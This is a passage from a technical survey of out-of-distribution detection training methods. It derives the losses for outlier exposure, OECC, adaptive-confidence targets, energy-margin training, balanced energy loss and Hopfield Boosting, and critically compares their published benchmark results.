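5. Multiply the second loss by a weight $\lambda$, add it to the first, and update the network.
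6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a few passes through the ID data.

The full loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[H(U;p)\big], \qquad H(U;p) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log p_i$$

$H(U;p)$ equals the KL penalty plus the constant $\log K$, so the two have the same gradient. The loss is therefore essentially that of Lee and colleagues, and the main change is the source of the outliers.

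Substituting the softmax formula shows how the penalty acts on the logits:

$$H(U;p) = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)} - \bar f(x), \qquad \frac{\partial H}{\partial f_i} = p_i - \frac{1}{K}$$

A gradient step lowers the logit of every class with a probability above $1/K$ and raises the others. As with ordinary cross-entropy, a step taken directly on the logits leaves their average $\bar f$ unchanged. The first term of $H$ is negative energy, so the penalty also raises the energy of outliers, which the method in the next section does directly.

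Suppose a ten-class classifier gives an outlier a probability of 0.9 for truck and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes, at about 0.011 each. Its loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{10}\big(\log 0.9 + 9 \log 0.0111\big) \approx 4.06$$

The minimum loss is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, which the classifier reaches when it assigns each class a probability of 0.1. The gradient is 0.8 for the truck logit and about -0.089 for each of the others. A gradient descent step of size 1, applied directly to the logits, reduces the confidence from 0.90 to 0.79 and the loss to 3.39.

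Hendrycks and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, values at which classification accuracy hardly changed. They fine-tuned most image classifiers for 10 epochs (passes through the ID data) and text classifiers for 2. Fine-tuning raised the error rate of their CIFAR-10 network only from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training with outliers from the start reduced the error rate to 4.26% and gave an FPR95 of 6.15%, compared with an FPR95 of 9.50% after fine-tuning. They still fine-tuned in their main experiments because it takes less time and sometimes less memory.

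### How much outlier exposure helps

The next table shows the main results. All of them use softmax confidence as the score and treat OOD as the positive class. The text results use FPR90, the false positive rate when the detector detects 90% of outliers. Each cell shows the percentage before and after outlier exposure.

| ID data | False positive measure | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
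| SVHN | FPR95 | 6.3 / 0.1 | 98.0 / 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 34.9 / 9.5 | 89.3 / 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 62.7 / 38.5 | 73.1 / 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | FPR95 | 66.3 / 14.0 | 64.9 / 92.2 |
| Places365 | FPR95 | 63.5 / 28.2 | 66.5 / 90.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | FPR90 | 42.4 / 4.9 | 82.7 / 97.7 |
| TREC (questions) | FPR90 | 43.5 / 0.8 | 82.1 / 99.3 |
| SST (film reviews) | FPR90 | 74.9 / 27.3 | 61.6 / 89.3 |

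The auxiliary outliers were web images from 80 Million Tiny Images for the first three rows, images from a 22,000-class version of ImageNet for the next two, and Wikipedia sentences for the text classifiers. They did not have to resemble the test outliers. For example, after training on ordinary web images, the SVHN classifier's FPR95 on icons and emojis fell from 11.4% to 0.3%.

These averages include some near-OOD tests on which outlier exposure hardly helped. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10 images, FPR95 fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%. For a Places365 classifier tested on scenes from 69 categories outside its own, it rose from 87.3% to 87.5%. On artificial blobs, the same two classifiers improved much more, from 58.0% to 12.1% and from 73.7% to 0.1%. Outlier exposure also helped more on other near-OOD tests. FPR95 fell from 43.5% to 28.0% for the CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-100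 images, and from 67.3% to 11.6% for the Tiny ImageNet classifier on other ImageNet classes. The Tiny ImageNet classifier's auxiliary outliers also came from ImageNet, which probably made that test easier.

Hendrycks and colleagues also compared real outliers with GAN images, using the published code of Lee and colleagues, and found that real outliers improved detection much more. They kept the code's default settings and tested one network on all the outlier collections, without tuning it for each. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 32.3% for an ordinary network, 37.3% after GAN training, and 11.8% when they fine-tuned the GAN-trained network on real outliers. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 66.6%, 66.2% and 49.0%. GAN training raised AUROC only slightly, from 88.1% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.2% to 69.3% on CIFAR-100.

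After outlier exposure, softmax confidence is no longer the best detection score, because the training pushes all the probabilities for outliers towards $1/K$ and softmax confidence uses only the largest. When Hendrycks and colleagues scored inputs by the cross-entropy $H(U;p)$ instead, FPR95 fell from 38.5% to 33.3% on CIFAR-100, from 14.0% to 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet and from 28.2% to 19.6% on Places365.

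### Density models, language models and reject classes

Outlier exposure also works with models that have no class probabilities, provided the penalty suits the score. Hendrycks and colleagues applied it to PixelCNN++, a generative model that computes the density of an image. Let $\text{nll}$ be the negative log-likelihood, which is high for images that the model considers improbable, and let $n$ be the number of pixels. For an ID image $x$ and an outlier $x'$, the loss is

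$$\max\{0,\; n + \text{nll}(x) - \text{nll}(x')\}$$

The loss falls to zero once the outlier's value exceeds the ID image's by at least $n$. The original model, trained on CIFAR-10, usually gave SVHN's house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images, as Glow did, and its AUROC on SVHN was only 15.8%. Outlier exposure raised this to 75.8%, but the model was still of little use on SVHN at the FPR95 threshold, where it flagged 86.9% of ID images as outliers. The average FPR95 over all the outlier collections fell from 66.6% to 46.4%.

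For language models, they kept the uniform target for next-word or next-character predictions on outlier text. They used newspaper text as the ID data, Wikipedia articles as auxiliary outliers, and emails, reviews and other web writing as test outliers. FPR90 fell from 48.5% to 1.0% for a model that predicts words, but only from 99.0% to 89.4% for one that predicts characters.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that adding a reject class, an extra class for inputs that fit none of the others, was less effective than scoring inputs with an ordinary classifier. Outlier exposure improved the reject-class approach but still left it less effective.

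Lee and colleagues compared a reject class with a uniform target on CIFAR-10, using SVHN house numbers as the training outliers. The network with a reject class reached an AUROC of 99.8% on SVHN. On LSUN, which it had not seen in training, its AUROC was 5.6%, compared with 34.8% for the network trained with the uniform target. Lee and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the training outliers. But both networks did worse than chance on LSUN, so the test mainly shows that SVHN was a poor choice of training outliers.

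Recent results with more varied outliers are closer. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared outlier exposure with OCL, which trains an extra outlier class. With ID as the positive class, OCL had a higher FPR95 than outlier exposure on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10 (14.44% against 13.13%) but a lower one for CIFAR-100 (51.10% against 54.82%). It was also slightly lower for ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes. An extra outlier class therefore seems a reasonable alternative to outlier exposure when the training outliers are diverse.

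### Effect on calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Hendrycks and colleagues adjusted each network's softmax temperature on held-out ID data, then measured calibration on equal numbers of ID and OOD images, counting every prediction on an OOD image as wrong. Outlier exposure reduced the calibration error, a root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, from 19.4% to 9.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 14.7% to 8.2% on CIFAR-100.

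This improvement mostly reflects the same effect as the detection result, because the error falls when the network is less confident on outliers. The measure gives no separate figure for ID images. Even a perfectly trained network could not reach zero error on this test, since softmax confidence cannot fall below $1/K$. Rescaling confidence so that $1/K$ becomes zero reduced the CIFAR-10 error further, to 6.7%.

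Lee and colleagues measured calibration only on ID images. On CIFAR-10, their GAN training reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 18.45% to 14.62%. Adjusting the temperature as well reduced the gap to 6.19%, compared with 7.07% for an ordinary network with the same adjustment. On ID data, temperature adjustment therefore improves calibration much more than training on outliers does.

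### Controlling confidence on ID data

The penalty on outliers can also reduce confidence on ID inputs, because both pass through the same network. Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, added a term to counteract this. Their method, OECC, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda_1\Big(A - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\max_i p_i\big]\Big)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_{\text{outliers}} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left|\frac{1}{K} - p_i\right|$$

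where $A$ is the classifier's accuracy on the training data before fine-tuning. The middle term keeps average ID confidence close to this accuracy. Training accuracy is usually higher than accuracy on new data, so the term may still leave the network overconfident on new inputs.

The last term replaces the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution with the sum of absolute differences from it. Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that the new penalty pulls all the probabilities evenly towards $1/K$. They also object that KL divergence is not a true distance because it is not symmetric, but this is a weak objection to a training loss, since both penalties have their minimum at the uniform output.

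The pull is not even on the logits, which are what training adjusts. If only the top class has a probability above $1/K$, the new penalty equals $2(p_{\max} - 1/K)$, and its gradient on the top logit is $2p_{\max}(1-p_{\max})$. For ten classes, the two gradients compare as follows, before multiplication by their weights:

| Confidence on the outlier | Outlier exposure | OECC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
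| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.02 |

OECC thus pushes hardest on outliers of middling confidence and very little on the most confident ones, where outlier exposure pushes hardest.

In the experiments OECC nevertheless detected more outliers. With OOD as positive, it lowered FPR95 from the 9.50% of outlier exposure to 6.56% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.50% to 28.89% on CIFAR-100. On film reviews, FPR90 fell from 27.33% to 17.91%. The comparison on images is not quite equal, because Papadopoulos and colleagues fine-tuned for 15 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100, while the outlier exposure figures come from networks fine-tuned for 10. They also report what each term contributes:

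| ID data | Terms added to cross-entropy | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy on ID data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 34.94 | 89.27 | 94.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier penalty | 8.87 | 96.72 | 92.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 6.56 | 98.40 | 93.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 62.66 | 73.11 | 75.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier penalty | 26.75 | 91.59 | 71.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | Both | 28.89 | 91.80 | 73.14 |

The confidence term recovers some of the accuracy lost to the outlier penalty. On CIFAR-100 it also raises FPR95 slightly, and the full method still loses 2.6 points of accuracy. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this loss insignificant, but Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen $\lambda$ specifically to avoid a loss of accuracy. Some of the gain over outlier exposure may therefore come from accepting a larger loss.

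### Softer targets for outliers

Wan and colleagues object to the uniform target. A school bus looks more like a truck than a cat, but the uniform target trains the network to give both classes the same logit. Each gradient step on this target, with step size $\eta$, shrinks the difference between logits $i$ and $j$ by $\eta(p_i - p_j)$. They call this "over-softening" and argue that it reduces the separation between ID inputs and outliers.

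Their method, AOE (Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure), uses a softened copy of the network's own output as the target. As in ODIN, a temperature $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities but keeps their order. In the earlier example, where the network assigns 0.9 to truck, a temperature of 2 gives a target of 0.5 for truck and about 0.056 for every other class. With this target held fixed, the gradient on the truck logit is 0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4, half as large as with the uniform target.

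The network learns the temperature $T$ during training. One loss term pushes the softened output towards uniform, which favours a high $T$, and another pushes the ordinary output towards the softened one, which favours a low $T$. Joint training updates the network's weights and $T$ together, while alternating training updates them in turn. Wan and colleagues found that $T$ settled between 1.5 and 2 from any starting value and then fell gradually towards the end of training.

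The theoretical case for AOE is weak. Wan and colleagues define separation as average ID confidence minus average outlier confidence. No output has lower confidence than the uniform one, so for a given level of ID confidence, uniform outputs on the training outliers maximise separation from them. The theorem offered against uniform targets gives an upper bound on separation, with a penalty for variation in outliers' logit gaps. But in the range the proof assumes, this penalty also shrinks as the average gap shrinks. AOE's own loss is also lowest at the uniform output, because only a uniform output is identical to its softened copy. If AOE helps, it must be because its gentler pull toward uniform outputs has a better effect on ID inputs or unseen outliers.

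The experiments used a ResNet-18, a common image network, and the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark. These are the FPR95 figures, in percent, with ID as positive and softmax confidence as the score:

| ID data | Test outliers | No outlier training | Outlier exposure | AOE, joint | AOE, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 48.17 | 19.84 | 17.44 | 18.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 31.72 | 13.13 | 10.62 | 11.88 |
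| CIFAR-100 | Near | 54.80 | 30.73 | 30.09 | 30.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 58.70 | 54.82 | 46.12 | 45.71 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 54.82 | 52.55 | 50.83 | 50.53 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 35.43 | 35.18 | 33.08 | 34.61 |

Outlier exposure itself performs much worse here than in the original paper. On ImageNet-200 it barely lowers FPR95, and its AUROC on far-OOD images is 88.21%, compared with 90.13% for a network trained without outliers.

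The near-OOD average for CIFAR-100 combines two very different results. With outlier exposure, FPR95 was 61.26% on CIFAR-10 images and 0.21% on Tiny ImageNet. The auxiliary outliers also came from Tiny ImageNet, though from other categories, so the second figure probably reflects the shared source more than a general ability to detect near-OOD images.

AOE improves on outlier exposure in every row, but usually by less than three points. The abstract's 9.11-point gain for far-OOD images on CIFAR-100 comes from alternating training, while joint training gained 8.70 points. Most of the joint version's gain comes from SVHN, where FPR95 fell from 51.84% to 24.72%. On the other three far-OOD collections, FPR95 fell by between 1.6 and 3.8 points. SVHN's house numbers have no obvious resemblance to any CIFAR-100 class, so preserved similarities between classes are unlikely to explain this gain.

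Two further results weaken that explanation. When Wan and colleagues gave the outliers random soft labels, which carry no information about similarity, far-OOD FPR95 on CIFAR-100 fell to 50.19%. This drop was about half as large as AOE's, though the exact share is uncertain because the figure varied by several points between runs. On a Wide Residual Network, AOE reduced far-OOD FPR95 only from 36.30% to 35.04%. Changing the network had a larger effect than changing the target, since plain outlier exposure on this network beat AOE on the ResNet-18.

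Wan and colleagues acknowledge that AOE depends on auxiliary outliers that partly resemble the ID classes. When the outliers are far from every class, the softened targets may be nearly uniform, in which case AOE differs little from ordinary outlier exposure.

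## Training for high energy on outliers

Outlier exposure lowers confidence on outliers and raises their energy only as a side effect. Liu and colleagues proposed training on the energy directly. Their loss pushes the energy of ID inputs below one margin and the energy of auxiliary outliers above another. After training, the detector flags inputs with high energy. FPR95 figures below treat ID inputs as positive unless stated otherwise.

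### The energy loss and its two margins

The loss adds two squared penalties to the usual cross-entropy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x))^2\big]\Big)$$

The loss penalises an ID input only when its energy is above $m_{\text{in}}$, and an outlier only when its energy is below $m_{\text{out}}$. The penalty is the squared distance to the margin. Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 and chose the margins that gave the lowest FPR95 on the artificial validation outliers of Hendrycks and colleagues. According to their appendix, the best $m_{\text{in}}$ was -23 for CIFAR-10 and -27 for CIFAR-100, and the best $m_{\text{out}}$ was -5 for both.

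The paper's main text swaps the two search ranges, giving -3, -5 and -7 for $m_{\text{in}}$ and values from -15 to -27 for $m_{\text{out}}$. A loss that used these values would do almost nothing. For example, with $m_{\text{in}} = -5$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -23$, an ID photograph and an outlier could both have an energy of -14 without incurring a penalty.

With the correct CIFAR-10 margins of -23 for ID photographs and -5 for outliers, an ID photograph with an energy of -15 is 8 above its margin, so its penalty is 64. An outlier with an energy of -12 is 7 below its margin, so its penalty is 49. Multiplied by $\lambda = 0.1$, these penalties add 6.4 and 4.9 to the loss. The cross-entropy of a photograph whose true class has a probability of 0.95 is only about 0.05, so the energy terms dominate the loss until the energies come close to their margins.

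The derivative of the energy with respect to logit $i$ is $-p_i$. A gradient step of size $\eta$, applied directly to the logits, therefore raises each of the photograph's logits by $1.6\,\eta\,p_i$ and lowers each of the outlier's by $1.4\,\eta\,p_i$. The factors 1.6 and 1.4 are $2\lambda$ times the distance to the margin. Because the probabilities sum to one, the photograph's logits rise by a total of $1.6\,\eta$. Energy training can therefore change the average logit, unlike cross-entropy and outlier exposure.

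Liu and colleagues also tried a loss with a single relative margin $m$, which compares an ID input with an outlier:

$$\max\big(0,\; E(x_{\text{in}}) - E(x_{\text{out}}) + m\big)$$

They found that the difference between the energies could be stable while the energies did not settle, and that training with two separate margins was more stable. The loss on the difference does not depend on the level of the energies. If $m = 18$, energies of -23 and -5 give a loss of zero, but so do energies of -123 and -105. Cross-entropy does not fix the level either, so both energies can drift together during training, which two absolute margins penalise.

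### What the two losses require of the logits

Outlier exposure constrains the differences between an outlier's logits, while the energy loss mainly constrains their level. The table shows three sets of logits that a ten-class network might give an outlier, with $m_{\text{out}} = -5$. The lowest possible outlier exposure penalty is 2.30.

| Outlier's logits | Softmax confidence | Energy | Outlier exposure penalty | Energy penalty |
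|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of 20 | 0.10 | -22.3 | 2.30 | 299 |
| One of 3, nine of -5 | 0.997 | -3.0 | 7.20 | 0 |
| Ten of 0 | 0.10 | -2.3 | 2.30 | 0 |

The detection score must match the training loss. If an outlier's ten logits are all 20, they satisfy outlier exposure perfectly, but their energy is close to the margin of -23 for ID inputs, so an energy detector would probably accept the outlier. If one logit is 3 and the other nine are -5, they satisfy the energy loss, but a detector based on softmax confidence would almost certainly accept the outlier.

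In practice, the two losses are more similar than these extreme cases suggest. For an outlier, the gradient of the outlier exposure penalty on logit $i$ is $p_i - 1/K$, while the gradient of negative energy is $p_i$. Because these gradients differ by the same amount for every class, steps on the two losses change the differences between logits in the same way, apart from their size. Only the energy step lowers the average logit. The energy step stops once the outlier passes its margin, whereas outlier exposure continues until the output is uniform.

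Outlier exposure is also unlikely to produce the ten logits of 20, because its training steps do not raise the average logit. If the average stays near zero, a uniform output has an energy of about -2.3, as in the last row.

The outlier exposure penalty $H(U;p)$ equals $-E(x) - \bar f(x)$, so when the average logit $\bar f$ is nearly constant, $H$ ranks inputs almost exactly as negative energy does. Hendrycks and colleagues found that, after outlier exposure, scoring with $H$ detected more outliers than scoring with softmax confidence. Part of the reported advantage of energy training may therefore come from a better score rather than the new loss.

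### Energy training compared with outlier exposure

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same Wide Residual Networks with each loss for ten epochs, using web images from 80 Million Tiny Images as auxiliary outliers. Energy fine-tuning took about six minutes on one graphics processor. They scored inputs by softmax confidence for the networks trained with outlier exposure and by energy for their own. The table gives FPR95 in percent and, for CIFAR-100, adds the Mahalanobis score, which is computed from a network's internal features without outlier training.

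| Test outliers | CIFAR-10, outlier exposure | CIFAR-10, energy | CIFAR-100, outlier exposure | CIFAR-100, energy | CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 12.94 | 5.34 | 61.11 | 57.01 | 39.39 |
| SVHN | 4.36 | 1.04 | 65.91 | 28.97 | 57.52 |
| Places365 | 19.07 | 9.00 | 57.92 | 51.23 | 88.83 |
| LSUN, cropped | 2.89 | 1.67 | 21.92 | 16.04 | 91.18 |
| LSUN, resized | 5.59 | 1.25 | 69.36 | 64.83 | 21.23 |
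| iSUN | 6.32 | 1.60 | 72.39 | 67.23 | 26.10 |
| Average | 8.53 | 3.32 | 58.10 | 47.55 | 54.04 |

Energy training had the lower FPR95 on every collection. The average reduction of 10.55 points on CIFAR-100 depends heavily on SVHN, where FPR95 fell by 37 points. On the other five collections, it fell by an average of 5.3 points. With SVHN as the ID data, energy training reduced average FPR95 from 4.03% to 2.45%.

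Classification accuracy changed little. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 5.16% before fine-tuning, 5.32% after outlier exposure and 4.87% after energy training (4.98% in the paper's text). On CIFAR-100, the three errors were 24.04%, 24.30% and 24.58%.

Energy training gave its weakest results for CIFAR-100 with the resized collections. On iSUN, it accepted 67.23% of the outliers, compared with 26.10% for the Mahalanobis score. Its AUROC was 79.36%, barely above the 78.91% of the energy score without outlier training. Internal features evidently contained information about these images that the trained logits did not. But the Mahalanobis score accepted about nine in ten outliers from Places365 and cropped LSUN, so it is not a general replacement. It may respond to visible traces of resizing, which could make outliers from iSUN and resized LSUN easy to detect with a feature-based score.

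Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each network once, with a fixed random seed. They averaged each result over ten random batches of test images, which reduces the sampling noise but does not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

Two later comparisons also favour energy training over outlier exposure. In *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hofmann, Schmid and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 five times with each loss. The average FPR95 was 5.84% for outlier exposure and 3.73% for energy training, with most of the difference coming from Places365. The average AUROCs were almost identical, at 98.90% and 98.92%. With a ResNet-50 and ImageNet's thousand classes as the ID data, FPR95 was 60.17% for outlier exposure and 51.60% for energy training.

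Choi, Jeong and Choi (2023), in *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection*, also found lower false positive rates with energy training, at 14.82% against 18.20% on CIFAR-10 and 43.02% against 51.72% on CIFAR-100. They do not say which class counts as positive, so their figures can be compared only with each other.

The effect on accuracy is less consistent. In Hofmann and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, energy training reached 91.32% accuracy, compared with 94.83% for outlier exposure. They trained for 100 epochs, whereas the original experiments fine-tuned for ten. When they fine-tuned an existing network on ImageNet for four epochs, the two methods differed in accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The loss of accuracy may therefore come mainly from long training with the energy penalty.

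Some test collections in the same experiments are not very informative. On CIFAR-10, both losses had an FPR95 of 0.00% on iSUN and resized LSUN. Hofmann and colleagues suspect that iSUN has the same resizing artefacts as resized LSUN. Their auxiliary outliers came from a low-resolution version of ImageNet, so the networks may have learned to recognise shrunken photographs. Without these two collections, the average FPR95 is 8.8% for outlier exposure and 5.6% for energy training.

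Both losses also assume that the auxiliary data contain no ID inputs. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022) drop this assumption in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* and train on a mixture of ID and OOD inputs.

### Choosing the margins, or doing without them

Energy depends on the size of a network's logits, so margins that suit one network may be wrong for another. Choi and colleagues used margins of -23 and -5 for CIFAR-10, but -12 and -6 for a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. Liu and colleagues found that results were not very sensitive to $m_{\text{out}}$ within the range they tried, but that setting $m_{\text{in}}$ too low could make training difficult and detection worse. They suggest searching for margins near the average energies that the network gives ID inputs and outliers before fine-tuning.

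*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detectors on plant disease classification, sets the margins from the data. It computes the energies of held-out ID images and held-out outliers with the original classifier, and uses the median of each group as its margin. About half of the images in each group therefore satisfy their margin from the start, and training acts mainly on the rest. This method avoids a search over margins but requires held-out outliers. If the original energies overlap heavily, the two medians are close together and the loss requires only a small gap between ID and outlier energies.

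*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies the same loss at every hidden convolutional layer, with one pair of margins for all layers. This keeps the number of settings small, although energies at different layers may differ in scale.

The margins also limit each energy range on only one side, so an outlier with an energy of 200 incurs no penalty, and neither does an ID input with an energy of -500. This is harmless for separate images, because both energies are on the correct side of any sensible threshold. But it can cause errors in graphs, where a detector may combine each node's score with its neighbours' scores. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) points out that one outlier with an extremely high energy raises the scores of the nodes around it. If a detector averaged the outlier's energy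 of 200 with an ID neighbour's -23, the neighbour would receive a score of 88.5 and be flagged.

A logistic loss removes the need to choose margins. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, introduced it for synthetic outliers, but it works in the same way for real ones. A small network $\phi$ takes the energy as its only input and returns a number that should be negative for ID inputs and positive for outliers. The loss is

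$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\log(1+e^{\phi(E(x))})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\log(1+e^{-\phi(E(x))})\big]$$

This is the standard loss for a two-class classifier. Suppose the learned $\phi$ places the boundary at an energy of -14, so that $\phi(E) = E + 14$. The ID photograph with an energy of -15 has a loss of 0.31, and the outlier at -12 has a loss of 0.13. Both losses are small because both inputs are on the correct side of the boundary, whereas the squared penalties were 64 and 49.

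The two losses also differ on extreme inputs. The slope of a squared penalty grows with the distance from the margin, so a few inputs with extreme energies on the wrong side can dominate a training step. The slope of the logistic loss with respect to $\phi$ never exceeds one. It also never reaches zero, so training continues to separate the energies, but with smaller and smaller gradients.

Du and colleagues call their loss completely "hyperparameter-free", unlike the squared penalties. It has no margins to set, but the full training objective still has a weight for the detection loss. Detection should use $\phi(E(x))$, as theirs does, because $\phi$ need not increase steadily with energy. If $\phi$ decreases anywhere, ranking inputs by energy alone gives a different order. The loss is still used, for example in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026).

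*Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines a logistic loss with extra logits to find unfamiliar objects in laser scans. The network has $2K$ logits, half for the ordinary classes and half "negative" logits for outliers. The score is the difference in energy between the two halves. Unlike the single relative margin that Liu and colleagues tried, this score compares two groups of logits for the same input, so adding a constant to all the logits does not change it. Outlier points are scarce in laser scans, and one weight in the loss corrects for this.

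### Weighting outliers by their predicted class

The losses described so far treat all auxiliary outliers alike. Choi and colleagues observed that a classifier assigns these outliers to its classes very unevenly. They trained a ResNet-18 on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class has 100 times as many images as the rarest. When they ran it on 300,000 web images, it labelled 25.0% as airplanes, 24.9% as cats and only 2.3% as horses. Their balanced energy loss penalises outliers more heavily when they resemble a frequently predicted class.

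They first estimate how common each predicted class is. If the original network assigns $N_i$ of the auxiliary outliers to class $i$, its share is $P_i = N_i / \sum_j N_j$. An exponent $\gamma$ controls how strongly differences between these shares count, and each outlier then receives a weight:

$$Z(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i(x)\,\frac{P_i^{\gamma}}{\sum_{j} P_j^{\gamma}}$$

Here $p_i(x)$ is the softmax probability of class $i$ for the outlier. At $\gamma = 0$ every outlier has the same weight, $1/K$. The penalty on outliers becomes

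$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\max(0,\; m_{\text{out}} + \alpha Z(x) - E(x))^2\, Z(x)\big]$$

where $\alpha$ sets how far the margin moves. The penalty on ID inputs stays the same. The paper prints the difference inside the maximum with the opposite sign, which would penalise outliers for having high energy, but its description of the method requires the form given here.

For the uneven version of CIFAR-10, Choi and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.75$ and $\alpha = 10$. With these settings, an outlier that the network confidently labels as an airplane has a weight of about 0.21 and a margin of -2.9, while one that it labels as a horse has a weight of about 0.04 and a margin of -4.6. If both have an energy of -12, their penalties are 17.6 and 1.9, a ratio of about nine.

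The balanced loss gives more weight to outliers in frequently predicted classes, even though outliers labelled as airplanes, for example, already appear more often in the loss. Methods for uneven data usually give more weight to rare cases instead. Choi and colleagues tested this reverse weighting with $\gamma = -0.75$. The average false positive rate was 39.82%, compared with 33.79% for the ordinary energy loss and 30.60% for the balanced loss. Accuracy fell to 64.24%, about ten points below the ordinary energy loss. The reverse weighting may do worse because test outliers also tend to fall into the frequently predicted classes, so better separation there helps most.

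Each cell in the next table gives the average false positive rate over six outlier collections, followed by classification accuracy, both in percent. The "long-tailed" versions have uneven class sizes.

| ID data | Outlier exposure | Energy training | Balanced energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, long-tailed | 51.74 / 69.79 | 33.79 / 74.53 | 30.60 / 76.22 |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | 76.73 / 38.93 | 64.54 / 40.65 | 61.15 / 41.05 |
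| CIFAR-10 | 18.20 / 93.37 | 14.82 / 93.30 | 14.51 / 93.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.72 / 74.33 | 43.02 / 74.95 | 42.93 / 74.83 |

The balanced loss helps when the ID classes are uneven, but not with every kind of outlier. For the long-tailed CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10 images, it raised the false positive rate from 82.60% to 85.16%. The long-tailed figures are averages over six runs that varied very little. On the ordinary datasets, the gains are 0.31 and 0.09 points, too small to justify two extra settings.

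The other clear gains are in semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel of an image. Choi and colleagues created outliers by pasting unfamiliar objects into street scenes, and the original network labelled 15% of the outlier pixels as road but only 0.1% as traffic light. On the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, a test set of unexpected objects on roads, the balanced loss reduced the false positive rate from 8.21% to 6.70%. On Road Anomaly, another set of road scenes, the rate fell from 53.01% to 46.60%, which is still high for a driving system.

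### Hopfield boosting

Hofmann and colleagues replaced the energy of the logits with one computed by comparing an input with stored examples. Their method, Hopfield Boosting, is named after Hopfield networks, which retrieve stored patterns by similarity, and boosting, which concentrates training on difficult examples.

A network first turns each image into a list of features, scaled to unit length. The similarity between two images is the dot product of their features. For an input with features $\xi$, let $A$ be the sum of $e^{\beta x \cdot \xi}$ over the stored ID examples $x$, and let $B$ be the same sum over the stored auxiliary outliers. Then $q = A/(A+B)$ measures how far the input resembles the ID examples more than the outliers, and the energy reduces to

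$$E_b(\xi) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(q\,(1-q)\big)$$

Unlike the energy of the logits, $E_b$ does not rise steadily from ID inputs to outliers. It is highest at $q = 0.5$, where an input resembles both groups equally, and falls towards either side. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 128 ID images at random, and 128 auxiliary outliers with probabilities proportional to $q(1-q)$.
2. Compute the cross-entropy on the ID images.
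3. Compute the average of $E_b$ over all 256 images, using the same images as the stored examples.
4. Multiply this average by a weight, 0.5 for CIFAR, add it to the cross-entropy, and update the network.
5. After each pass through the ID data, recompute the sampling probabilities for 500,000 auxiliary outliers.

An outlier with $q = 0.5$ is about 25 times as likely to be drawn as one with $q = 0.01$. Lowering $E_b$ then moves images away from the boundary, so ID images gather near other ID images and outliers near other outliers. To score a new input, the detector computes $\log(A/B)/\beta$, which is high for inputs that resemble the ID data. $E_b$ would not work as a score because it is low for both clear ID inputs and clear outliers.

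The detector still needs stored data after training. Hofmann and colleagues kept the features of 50,000 ID images and 50,000 auxiliary outliers in memory, which added 7.5% to a ResNet-18's processing time per image.

On CIFAR-10, Hopfield Boosting had an accuracy of 94.02% and an average FPR95 of 0.92%, compared with 3.73% for energy training. On ImageNet, FPR95 fell from 51.60% to 36.60%. The largest gain was on iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plants and animals, where FPR95 fell from 49.02% to 11.11%. But on Textures, Hopfield Boosting was worse than energy training, at 44.59% against 29.67%.

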